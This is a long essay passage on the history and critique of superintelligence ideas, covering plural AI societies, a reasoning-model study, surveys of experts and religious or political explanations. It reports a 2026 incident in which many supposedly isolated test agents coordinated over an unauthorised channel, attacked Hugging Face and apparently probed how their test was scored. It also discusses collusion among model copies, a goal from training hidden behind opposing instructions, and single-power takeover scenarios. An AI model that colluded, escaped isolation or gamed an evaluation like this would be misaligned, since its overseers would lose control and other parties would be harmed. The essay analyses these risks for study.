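Evans and colleagues then extend the sequence to AI. Developers train language models on a vast record of human communication, so the models inherit the products of this social intelligence. They add that reasoning models carry on internal debates as they reason. Agents can also copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results. People already work with agents in shifting arrangements, where one person may direct many agents or one AI may serve many people. Evans and colleagues expect billions of people to interact with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents, and they think intelligence will then grow "like a city".

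They think training models on human corrections, much as a parent teaches a child, can't work for billions of agents. So they propose designing institutions for agents, with fixed roles like those of a judge or a jury. An AI working for a labour department might audit a company's hiring software, and an AI in the courts might check an AI used by the executive branch. They worry that people who fear a single machine will make policies against something that may never exist.

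The historical argument has two weaknesses. First, individual minds did change. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over about three million years, and although larger social groups may have driven that growth, it still made individual brains more capable. Second, one group can dominate the rest even if its intelligence has a social origin. Homo sapiens became powerful through cooperation, and every other human species has disappeared.

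The comparison with evolution may even support the idea of a single superintelligence. Evans and colleagues cite the "major transitions" of evolutionary biology, in which separate organisms combine into a larger unit, as when single cells evolved into animals. An animal's cells are numerous and specialised, but they have mostly lost their independence, and a cell that escapes the body's controls and keeps multiplying can cause cancer. If AI agents went through a similar transition, they could become a single organism with trillions of parts.

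### The society-of-thought study

The claim about internal debates comes from an earlier study, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the *Science* article. Kim, Lai and colleagues gave six models 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The other four were ordinary chat models.

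Another AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the working and counted four behaviours typical of conversation: asking and answering questions, changing perspective, bringing perspectives into conflict, and reconciling them. R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely to ask and answer questions than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same starting point. It was also 21.3 points more likely to change perspective and 19.1 points more likely to reconcile different views. For QwQ-32B, the differences from its ordinary counterpart ranged from 29 to 46 points across the four behaviours. Kim and colleagues adjusted for the length of the working, so the differences aren't just a result of longer texts.

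Gemini also estimated how many distinct voices each piece of working contained, along with their personalities and expertise. In the working for one chemistry problem, it identified five voices, including a sceptical checker. To test this method, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the actual numbers. It assigned 82 percent of the text to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69 percent when there were four. This shows that Gemini can separate voices when a text has several speakers, but not that a model's working contains several voices, since Gemini may also find distinct voices in the notes of one person who keeps changing their mind.

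Kim and colleagues also tried to change the behaviour directly. In a smaller model of 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate R1, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with surprise in conversation, as when someone says "Oh!" They strengthened this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, in which it had to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and all four conversational behaviours increased.

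That effect is large, but it is less clear that conversation caused it. When Kim and colleagues weakened the same pattern, the conversational behaviours became rarer, but accuracy fell only to 23.8 percent. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening an unrelated one. The surprise pattern also made the model check its results more often. It may have helped mostly by making the model stop and reconsider, which people can do without imagining a discussion.

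In the last experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a model of 3 billion parameters on similar puzzles and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent, and its reasoning more often included self-questioning and conflicting approaches, although the training rewarded neither. Models first trained on written dialogues also improved faster than models first trained on a single voice solving the same problems. After 40 steps, accuracy was 38 percent for the models trained on dialogues and 28 percent for the others. With a different small model, the figures were 40 and 18 percent after 150 steps. With the first model, however, a version that had neither kind of initial training eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

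Evans and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that this conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of models such as R1 on hard problems. The experiments that changed the models' behaviour used small models, mostly on an arithmetic game, while the evidence about the large models is statistical. Kim and colleagues are more careful, and leave open whether the models' reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion.

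The voices in R1's working hardly matter to the larger question of who would rule, because an AI that carefully considers both sides of every question could still be a dictator. The voices belong to one network, and they disappear when it finishes the problem. None of them can own a computer, refuse an order or leave.

### Who believed in a single mind

Evans and colleagues present their view as correcting a familiar story about "a single, titanic mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence". They cite Vinge's 1993 essay for the singularity and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* for the titanic mind.

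The attribution fits neither Vinge nor Kurzweil well. Only one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence was a stand-alone AI, and he thought separate, unchanging minds belonged to the human past. Kurzweil's subtitle was *When Humans Transcend Biology*, and he expected people to merge with their machines, partly through tiny devices in the brain. He did imagine intelligence eventually spreading through the whole universe, which is closer to the idea of one mind, but that intelligence would descend from human civilisation rather than be a machine that had left everyone behind.

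Yudkowsky's Sysop would have been a much better example. Vinge believed in a runaway increase in intelligence and expected many minds to take part in it, so the mistake makes the plural view look like an alternative to the singularity when it can be a version of it.

### How many systems could become one power

Counting AI systems is harder than counting people, because a company can run a million copies of one model. The copies have the same weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw one time in ten, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand, but three copies of the same reviewer might all miss it one time in ten.

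Groups of models can also agree too easily. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports on sessions in which AI agents developed research ideas together. Of the sessions with a leader, about 61 percent included deferential openings such as "Building on...", and fewer than 1 percent included openings that expressed disagreement. Polite openings can precede real criticism, so the first figure probably overstates the deference. But models can converge without a leader too. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) describes earlier research in which leaderless populations of models developed shared names for things and shared biases.

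Copies of one AI model may agree too easily without sharing a goal. Two opposing lawyers could use copies of the same model, and each copy would argue for its own client. The danger is a goal that comes from training rather than from instructions, because every copy would have it. Opposing instructions might then hide the shared goal until the copies had a chance to act on it.

Drexler argued that collusion among AI systems is easy to disrupt. Developers could, for instance, use models with different training, restrict what they can send one another, and reward any system that exposes collusion. These precautions seem sensible, but using a variety of models costs more than running more copies of the best one.

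Agents with different aims can still form one power if something coordinates them. Soldiers who disagree about politics can fight as one army. Evans and colleagues themselves point out that a corporation or a state acts as a unit that no individual member fully controls. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and lists large groups of AI agents as one of four routes to it. The other three are larger versions of existing systems, new methods, and recursive improvement. A laboratory could combine these routes by setting a million agents to design their successors, and that one laboratory might gain the lead even though many agents did the work.

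That possibility also limits what we can infer from the present variety of AI systems. Today's agents belong to several companies of roughly similar ability, and none has gone through runaway self-improvement. If one company's agents began to improve themselves much faster than everyone else's, that variety could disappear. Evans and colleagues give reasons to expect intelligence to be social, but they don't show that the societies would remain equal.

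Bostrom's definition also makes it harder to argue that plurality refutes step 5, the claim that one intelligence will rule. His singleton can contain many independent minds, and he thought a ruling machine might use artificial evolution to make them more varied if that helped it achieve its goals. If the whole world adopted the checks and balances that Evans and colleagues recommend, under one constitution that nobody could leave, the result would probably be a singleton too. Their argument is a reason to doubt that a single mind will rule, but a single political order remains quite possible unless several of the institutions stay independent, with no common authority above them.

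### The agents that were supposed to be isolated

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case so far of a large group of AI agents acting together against their developers' wishes. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

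Someone who expects many systems to become one power can point to how readily the agents combined. They found a way to communicate, and more than half took part in the same project, without any agent having to conquer the others. This is a serious warning for developers whose safety plans depend on keeping agents apart, as some of the precautions against collusion do.

But about 500 agents didn't join, which is hard to explain if the whole group had a single will. The numbers alone don't show whether those agents refused, were busy with something else, or never saw the relevant messages. If they refused, that would be encouraging, because it would mean that agents from one company can differ when it matters.

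The way the attack came to light also supports Evans and colleagues' case for independent checks. Hugging Face, a separate company with good reason to report the attack, noticed it and disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If one organisation had run both the agents and the systems they attacked, outsiders might never have known.

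## Religious, political and social explanations of the idea

In the 1990s a few hundred programmers, philosophy graduates and libertarians became convinced that a singularity was coming, while most AI researchers, who knew the machines better, did not. Some critics think these people were expressing religious hopes in a new form. Others attribute the belief to politics and money, or to the experience of watching computers get faster for decades. The believers may instead have come across a good argument early.

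### A direction to history

In *A Law of Acceleration (1904)*, a chapter of his autobiography reproduced by Standard Ebooks, Henry Adams extrapolated from the power people got from coal, which he estimated had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a ship of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that for every ten years back gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough.

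Adams reached several conclusions from this that singularitarians later drew from advances in microchips. He wrote that nobody could expect such a law "to relax its energy to suit the convenience of man", and that resistance was futile. He also thought that an American living in 2000 would control unlimited power and think in ways that earlier minds couldn't imagine, so people in 1900 had little hope of educating them. These are early versions of step 2 (the runaway), step 3 (nobody can stop it) and Vinge's event horizon.

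The chapter contains nothing like step 4 or step 5. No machine in it designs another, and Adams thought history had moved from unity into multiplicity since 1200, which is the opposite of ending in one ruler. He was also less certain of his law than its wording suggests. He began by warning that images are not arguments, and he allowed that the mind would reach a limit if it grew like a vegetable.

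Adams's example shows that living through a long period of exponential growth can be enough to suggest the idea of runaway growth. It is much weaker evidence that singularitarians inherited the idea, because Fisher and Severini list him among the forerunners whom most accounts of the movement overlook.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist, argued in *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, that evolution moves towards greater complexity and consciousness. He thought human minds would eventually converge on an "Omega Point", which he identified with Christ. This is closer to step 5 than anything Vinge wrote, although Teilhard imagined a union of everyone rather than one mind defeating the rest.

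The physicist Frank Tipler borrowed the name for his theory in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He expected the universe to stop expanding and collapse. He thought intelligent life would steer the collapse so that it could do an infinite amount of computing before the end. It would use some of that computing to bring back everyone who had ever lived, as simulations. Like Yudkowsky's series of ever shorter doublings, this fits infinite thinking into a finite time. In 1998 astronomers found that the universe's expansion was speeding up, which made the collapse unlikely.

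Within the singularity movement, Kurzweil's account of the universe most clearly gives history a purpose. He plotted the first chemical structures, life, brains and technology on a curve that he traced back to the Big Bang. In his account, the curve leads to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s, after which intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises the matter of the universe into an efficient computer. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Fisher and Severini point out that he describes the spread of order as the "meaning" and "purpose" of technological change.

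The purpose Kurzweil sees in the universe also helps support his prediction. A trend in computer chips might stop, but a tendency built into the universe presumably won't, so he can call the singularity our destiny, whereas Bostrom calls superintelligence likely. Vinge showed a milder form of this confidence in his 1983 essay. Fisher and Severini note that he was more certain that the singularity would happen than about how it would happen, and that he thought the technical details were "not important".

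### How far the comparison with religion goes

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil in detail with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, the writer feels trapped in a bad world and a weak body, expects a new world soon, and hopes to live there in a better body. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn reached a similar view from experience. She became absorbed in Kurzweil's work after leaving evangelical Christianity, and later recognised in it much of what she had given up. Fisher and Severini credit her with showing strong similarities between Teilhard and the singularitarians, and possibly a direct historical link.

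The biologist Julian Huxley is the best candidate for that link. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's book two years later.

In 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko suggested that an otherwise benevolent superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it. Commentators have compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the stakes are so high. Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years. The episode is evidence that some members thought in a religious pattern, but Yudkowsky objected, and it doesn't explain why people had joined the forum.

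Geraci's description fits Moravec and Kurzweil well, since both hoped to escape death by leaving their bodies. It fits Good poorly, because he treated runaway machine intelligence as an engineering forecast that included harms, and by 1998 he was comparing humanity to lemmings. Yudkowsky once hoped for something like paradise under a Sysop, but he now expects a superintelligence to kill everyone and asks governments to ban it.

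Defenders of the idea often cite the movement's worry about extinction as proof that it can't be a salvation cult, but the Book of Revelation is full of catastrophe too. The difference is that a religious apocalypse includes a promise to rescue the faithful. Good's comparison of humans to lemmings includes no such promise, and neither does *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Most LessWrong readers have described themselves as atheists in the site's own surveys. This counts against the theory that they were consciously religious, but is compatible with the theory that the singularity replaced a religion they had lost. The second theory predicts that believers in the singularity were more likely than other programmers to have had a religious upbringing, but nobody seems to have checked whether this is true.

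### Libertarians and billionaires

The political explanation starts with the Extropians. Someone who thinks that governments can't plan an economy will readily believe that they can't stop a technology, so libertarian politics could have made step 3 attractive. It should have made step 5 less attractive. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines extropianism partly as the belief that people should create or become "innumerable kinds" of posthuman minds, and many Extropians recoiled from the Sysop.

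In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* (2021), the political theorist Apolline Taillandier describes how transhumanist thought changed. Early writers celebrated free markets and unlimited growth, while later ones worried about human extinction and wanted institutions to prevent it. If this account is right, the belief in superintelligence outlasted the libertarianism that first accompanied it. Libertarianism may have helped attract the first believers, but it can't explain why the belief persisted.

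The science writer Adam Becker focuses more on wealth. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he argues that visions of superintelligence and space colonies let technology billionaires present their companies' growth as the rescue of humanity, and that these visions also offer an escape from every limit, including death.

In 1995 the Extropy Institute was a room in Max More's apartment, and the large gifts from Peter Thiel and others came a decade later, so money doesn't explain why the first believers accepted the idea. It is probably a large part of why the idea reached Oxford and DeepMind, when most ideas from small mailing lists never spread beyond them.

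El Louadi argues that fear of superintelligence mainly serves to distract the public from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. He draws on Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, and Shoshana Zuboff, a business scholar. He says dominant firms can then pose as the only credible guardians of safety and escape antitrust and privacy rules.

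Some firms may well have benefited in this way, but the idea is older than the companies, so it did not originate with them. Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants AI built faster, also suspects self-interest, but in people who warn about AI. Fisher and Severini quote him dismissing them as naive ideologues or as opportunists who hope regulation will keep out competitors. Yet in a review of writing on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) name Andreessen among those whose ties to Vice President Vance helped to move such risks to the centre of American policy, which seems inconsistent with his contempt for people who worry about them. Anyone who explains the idea by self-interest needs to specify whose interest is involved and which policy serves it.

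### The charge of descent from eugenics

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most serious political charge, that the values behind much of the effort to build human-level AI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They summarise this thesis in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page published by Gebru's institute, DAIR. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a family of philosophies about humanity's future in space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

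Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first tried to control who had children. The second, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, appeared in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. Its supporters deny any connection with the prejudices of the first wave, but Gebru and Torres doubt this.

Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to a guide to these movements published by Globaia. He therefore connects transhumanism to both eugenics and Teilhard's religion, and we can't tell from his influence which mattered more. Support for eugenics was also common among educated people of his generation, on the left as well as the right, so many ideas from that period can be traced partly to a eugenicist.

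More direct evidence comes from the writings of Good and Bostrom. In his 1962 essay, Good named specially bred geniuses as the main hope if machines failed. In a 1996 email to the Extropians list, Bostrom used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised for the email in January 2023.

Even so, the charge of eugenics fits transhumanist plans for better humans much more closely than it fits the self-improving machine. Eugenicists wanted to improve human heredity, whereas Good's intelligence explosion would make differences in human heredity almost irrelevant. Vinge feared that enhanced people would form a sinister elite.

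The history could point to one real weakness in the argument, if singularitarians adopted a single scale of intelligence without examining it. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also helped to establish the practice of ranking people by inherited mental ability, and Good's argument ranks machines from worse to better in a similar way. But Kevin Kelly found the same weakness by thinking about intelligence, without tracing the idea's history, and Chalmers's answer to it doesn't depend on a single scale.

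Gebru's other work suggests a different social explanation. She told TIME that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, although the industry depends on badly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries. Hidden labour makes AI look more independent than it is. This may explain some of the public's reaction to chatbots, but it cannot explain Good's ideas in 1959, because the industry did not exist then.

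In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that the doomsayers and the enthusiasts come from the same bundle of beliefs and differ over what will happen next. This is Torres's answer to people who say the two camps can't share an ideology. The argument is largely right as a description of who knew whom, but it is weaker as an explanation, because a bundle that produces both "build it as fast as possible" and "never build it" doesn't predict very much. Asterisk asks whether the label for this bundle is informative at all.

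### Decades of faster computers

Many of the first singularitarians had grown up with computers that doubled in power every couple of years. Adams had reacted similarly to the technology of his own century. He recalled that before he was six he had seen four impossible things become real: the ocean steamer, the railway, the telegraph and the photograph.

This explains the dates in the forecasts very well. Moravec, Vinge and the young Yudkowsky all got their dates by extending the hardware trend. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman predicted a future that was "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable".

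Moore's law doesn't explain where the idea of machines designing better machines came from, because Good described it in 1959 and Gordon Moore didn't publish his observation about transistors until April 1965. Nor does it explain why these futurists in particular were convinced, since chip engineers and AI researchers watched the same trend more closely. Fisher and Severini report that Ben Goertzel, himself an enthusiast, wrote in 2007 that the vast majority of AI researchers were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's outlook.

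If progress in hardware had been the main cause, belief in the singularity should also have weakened when that progress slowed. Processor clock speeds stopped climbing quickly in about 2005, but the belief had its greatest success over the next twenty years. By then, neural networks had given people a new reason to hold it.

### Whether people believed it because the arguments were good

Turing, Good and Solomonoff had all written about machines surpassing people before there was a movement. In his 1972 survey of computer scientists, the AI researcher Donald Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of the respondents called the risk negligible, but most of the others called it substantial. The worry had therefore occurred to ordinary researchers sixteen years before the first issue of *Extropy*. This favours the plain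 explanation, at least for the idea that machines might get out of control.

Bareis and colleagues are much less impressed by the arguments. They searched two academic databases in September 2024, found 233 publications on AI and existential risk, and narrowed them down to 81 peer-reviewed papers. These papers made many bold claims with little support, often described machines as if they were people, and included little about infrastructure, companies or politics. One paper, for instance, predicted that AI would develop motives when it became aware of its own mortality.

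The sample Bareis and colleagues used is a poor test of whether the original arguments were good, because most of the influential work appeared in books, reports and blog posts. They acknowledge that such publications dominate the debate. They also hold that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. That is true of the story as a whole, but researchers can measure parts of it, such as whether each improvement to AI makes the next one easier.

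Fisher and Severini take a position between these two. They group the strong and weak believers in a transformation by AI together as "transformationalists", and divide those who doubt it into strong and weak "skeptics". Weak skeptics, such as Theodore Modis, also try to forecast the long run but use different curves. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think such forecasts are impossible or not worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead, comes close to this view.

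In their view, the camps disagree on three questions that technical knowledge does not settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural networks, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed".

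Fisher and Severini criticize both camps. They say that in *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, avoids Kurzweil's cosmic purpose only by treating technology itself as a force with its own fate. But Modis also relies heavily on one curve. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population, but in the United States it has passed 90 percent.

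They conclude that a transformationalist has to show that machine intelligence is possible, that history will keep working in roughly the same way, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They say certainty about all three looks more like faith than science. This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil, but Good's argument needs only the first. The intelligence explosion he described would be a break with earlier history, and Yudkowsky told Hanson in 2008 that it was a mistake to extend old trends through such a break. The first condition is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because a machine that designs better machines can keep the cycle of improvement going even if a philosopher denies that it understands anything.

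Their most useful point is a warning that if human-level AI ever becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Belief can't make a self-improving program work, but it can start a race. Step 3 is therefore partly a claim about what people think, and how the idea spread affects whether that claim is true.

### The dispute over expert surveys

Fisher and Severini also accuse Bostrom of reintroducing singularitarian assumptions. In *Superintelligence* he rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's ways of predicting dates and relied on surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini argue that if the experts had absorbed their views from singularitarians, the surveys only hid that influence and made it look scientific.

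Müller and Bostrom (2016) conducted the main survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 (31 percent) replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They coined the term to avoid words like "singularity" that would associate the survey with one camp.

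| Group | Replies | Year with a 50% chance (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
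| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

Fisher and Severini object that about 68 percent of the replies came from conferences that the surveyors ran, but that figure combines two very different audiences. People at the philosophy conference were often critical of grand claims about AI, and one of its main speakers was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for attacking such claims. The likely singularitarians were at the general intelligence conferences, which supplied 42 percent of the replies. Forty-six percent of that group thought that copying a human brain into a computer could contribute to machine intelligence, while none of the most-cited authors did.

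The accusation makes little difference to the predicted date. Bostrom concluded that human-level machines would probably arrive by the middle of the century, and the most-cited authors gave 2050. It matters much more for the estimated chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years, which the general intelligence group put at 90 percent and the most-cited authors at 50 percent. The combined figure of 75 percent depends heavily on who attended which conference.

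Both figures could also be skewed because people who think the subject is nonsense don't answer. Dreyfus refused, calling the survey biased and a waste of time. In their letter to the most-cited authors, Müller and Bostrom also mentioned that the results would appear in a book called *Superintelligence*. They pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to show much.

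People who choose to attend an event on AI risk can hold very different views from AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a discussion at Harvard University put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI at about 50 percent before it began. The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5 percent. The question's wording and the date also differed, so self-selection explains only part of the gap.

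The 2023 figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times. Its leader, Katja Grace, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues, about 20,000 people, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Fifteen percent replied. The median estimate of the risk was also 5 percent among those who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the figure can't have come only from people already worried about AI.

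This is a good answer to the complaint about who replies. It answers Fisher and Severini less completely, since a researcher who has barely thought about the subject may be repeating what others say. The number is also sensitive to how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, describes an earlier survey by the same institute about human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent. When the question asked for odds in the form "one in X" and listed rare events such as lightning strikes for comparison, the median was one in 15 million.

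AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that 10 percent of those invited replied and that 1,580 people remained in the analysis. The median estimate for when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098, and nobody has explained the 56-year difference between two such similar questions.

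The median forecast moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The largest change, twelve years, followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A religious or political outlook wouldn't shift that suddenly, so researchers seem to have been reacting to what AI could do, the publicity around it, or both. None of these surveys asked whether one machine would rule the others, so they don't provide expert support for step 5.

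### What would tell the explanations apart

An idea with a religious origin can still be true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the theory because it resembled the creation story. His being a priest stopped mattering to the argument after astronomers detected radiation left over from the early universe in the 1960s.

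The reasons people hold a belief affect how much weight their agreement deserves. If a thousand people believe something because it comforts them or because their employer rewards it, their number is very little evidence that the belief is true.

The idea can also resemble religion without having come from it. Scholars work out how manuscripts are related by looking for shared mistakes, because two scribes can copy a correct word independently but rarely make the same odd error. The same method could work here. Good's argument leads directly to a being far more capable than people, so that being's likeness to a god is not evidence of where the idea came from. The argument does not imply that the dead will be brought back, but Tipler promised this, and Kurzweil hopes to recreate his father from the papers and photographs he has kept. Details like these are better evidence of inherited religious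 hopes, and they are missing from Good's work and most of Vinge's.

Letters and reading lists could show what the early believers had read, and when. The most useful record would be the messages sent on the Extropians list while it was private, before 1996. The religious explanation would be much stronger if members discussed Teilhard and Tipler before they discussed Good, and weaker if they had already read Vinge's novels and believed in free markets when they joined.

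Researchers could survey believers and a comparison group of programmers about their upbringing, their politics and what first convinced them. But memory is unreliable, and people like to say they were persuaded by reasons, so it would be better to question students before they encounter the idea and again a few years later.

Researchers could test the arguments more directly by giving people Good's inference without the names and the word "singularity", along with a version containing a deliberate flaw, such as gains that shrink in every generation. Readers who accept both versions equally are responding to something other than the reasoning.
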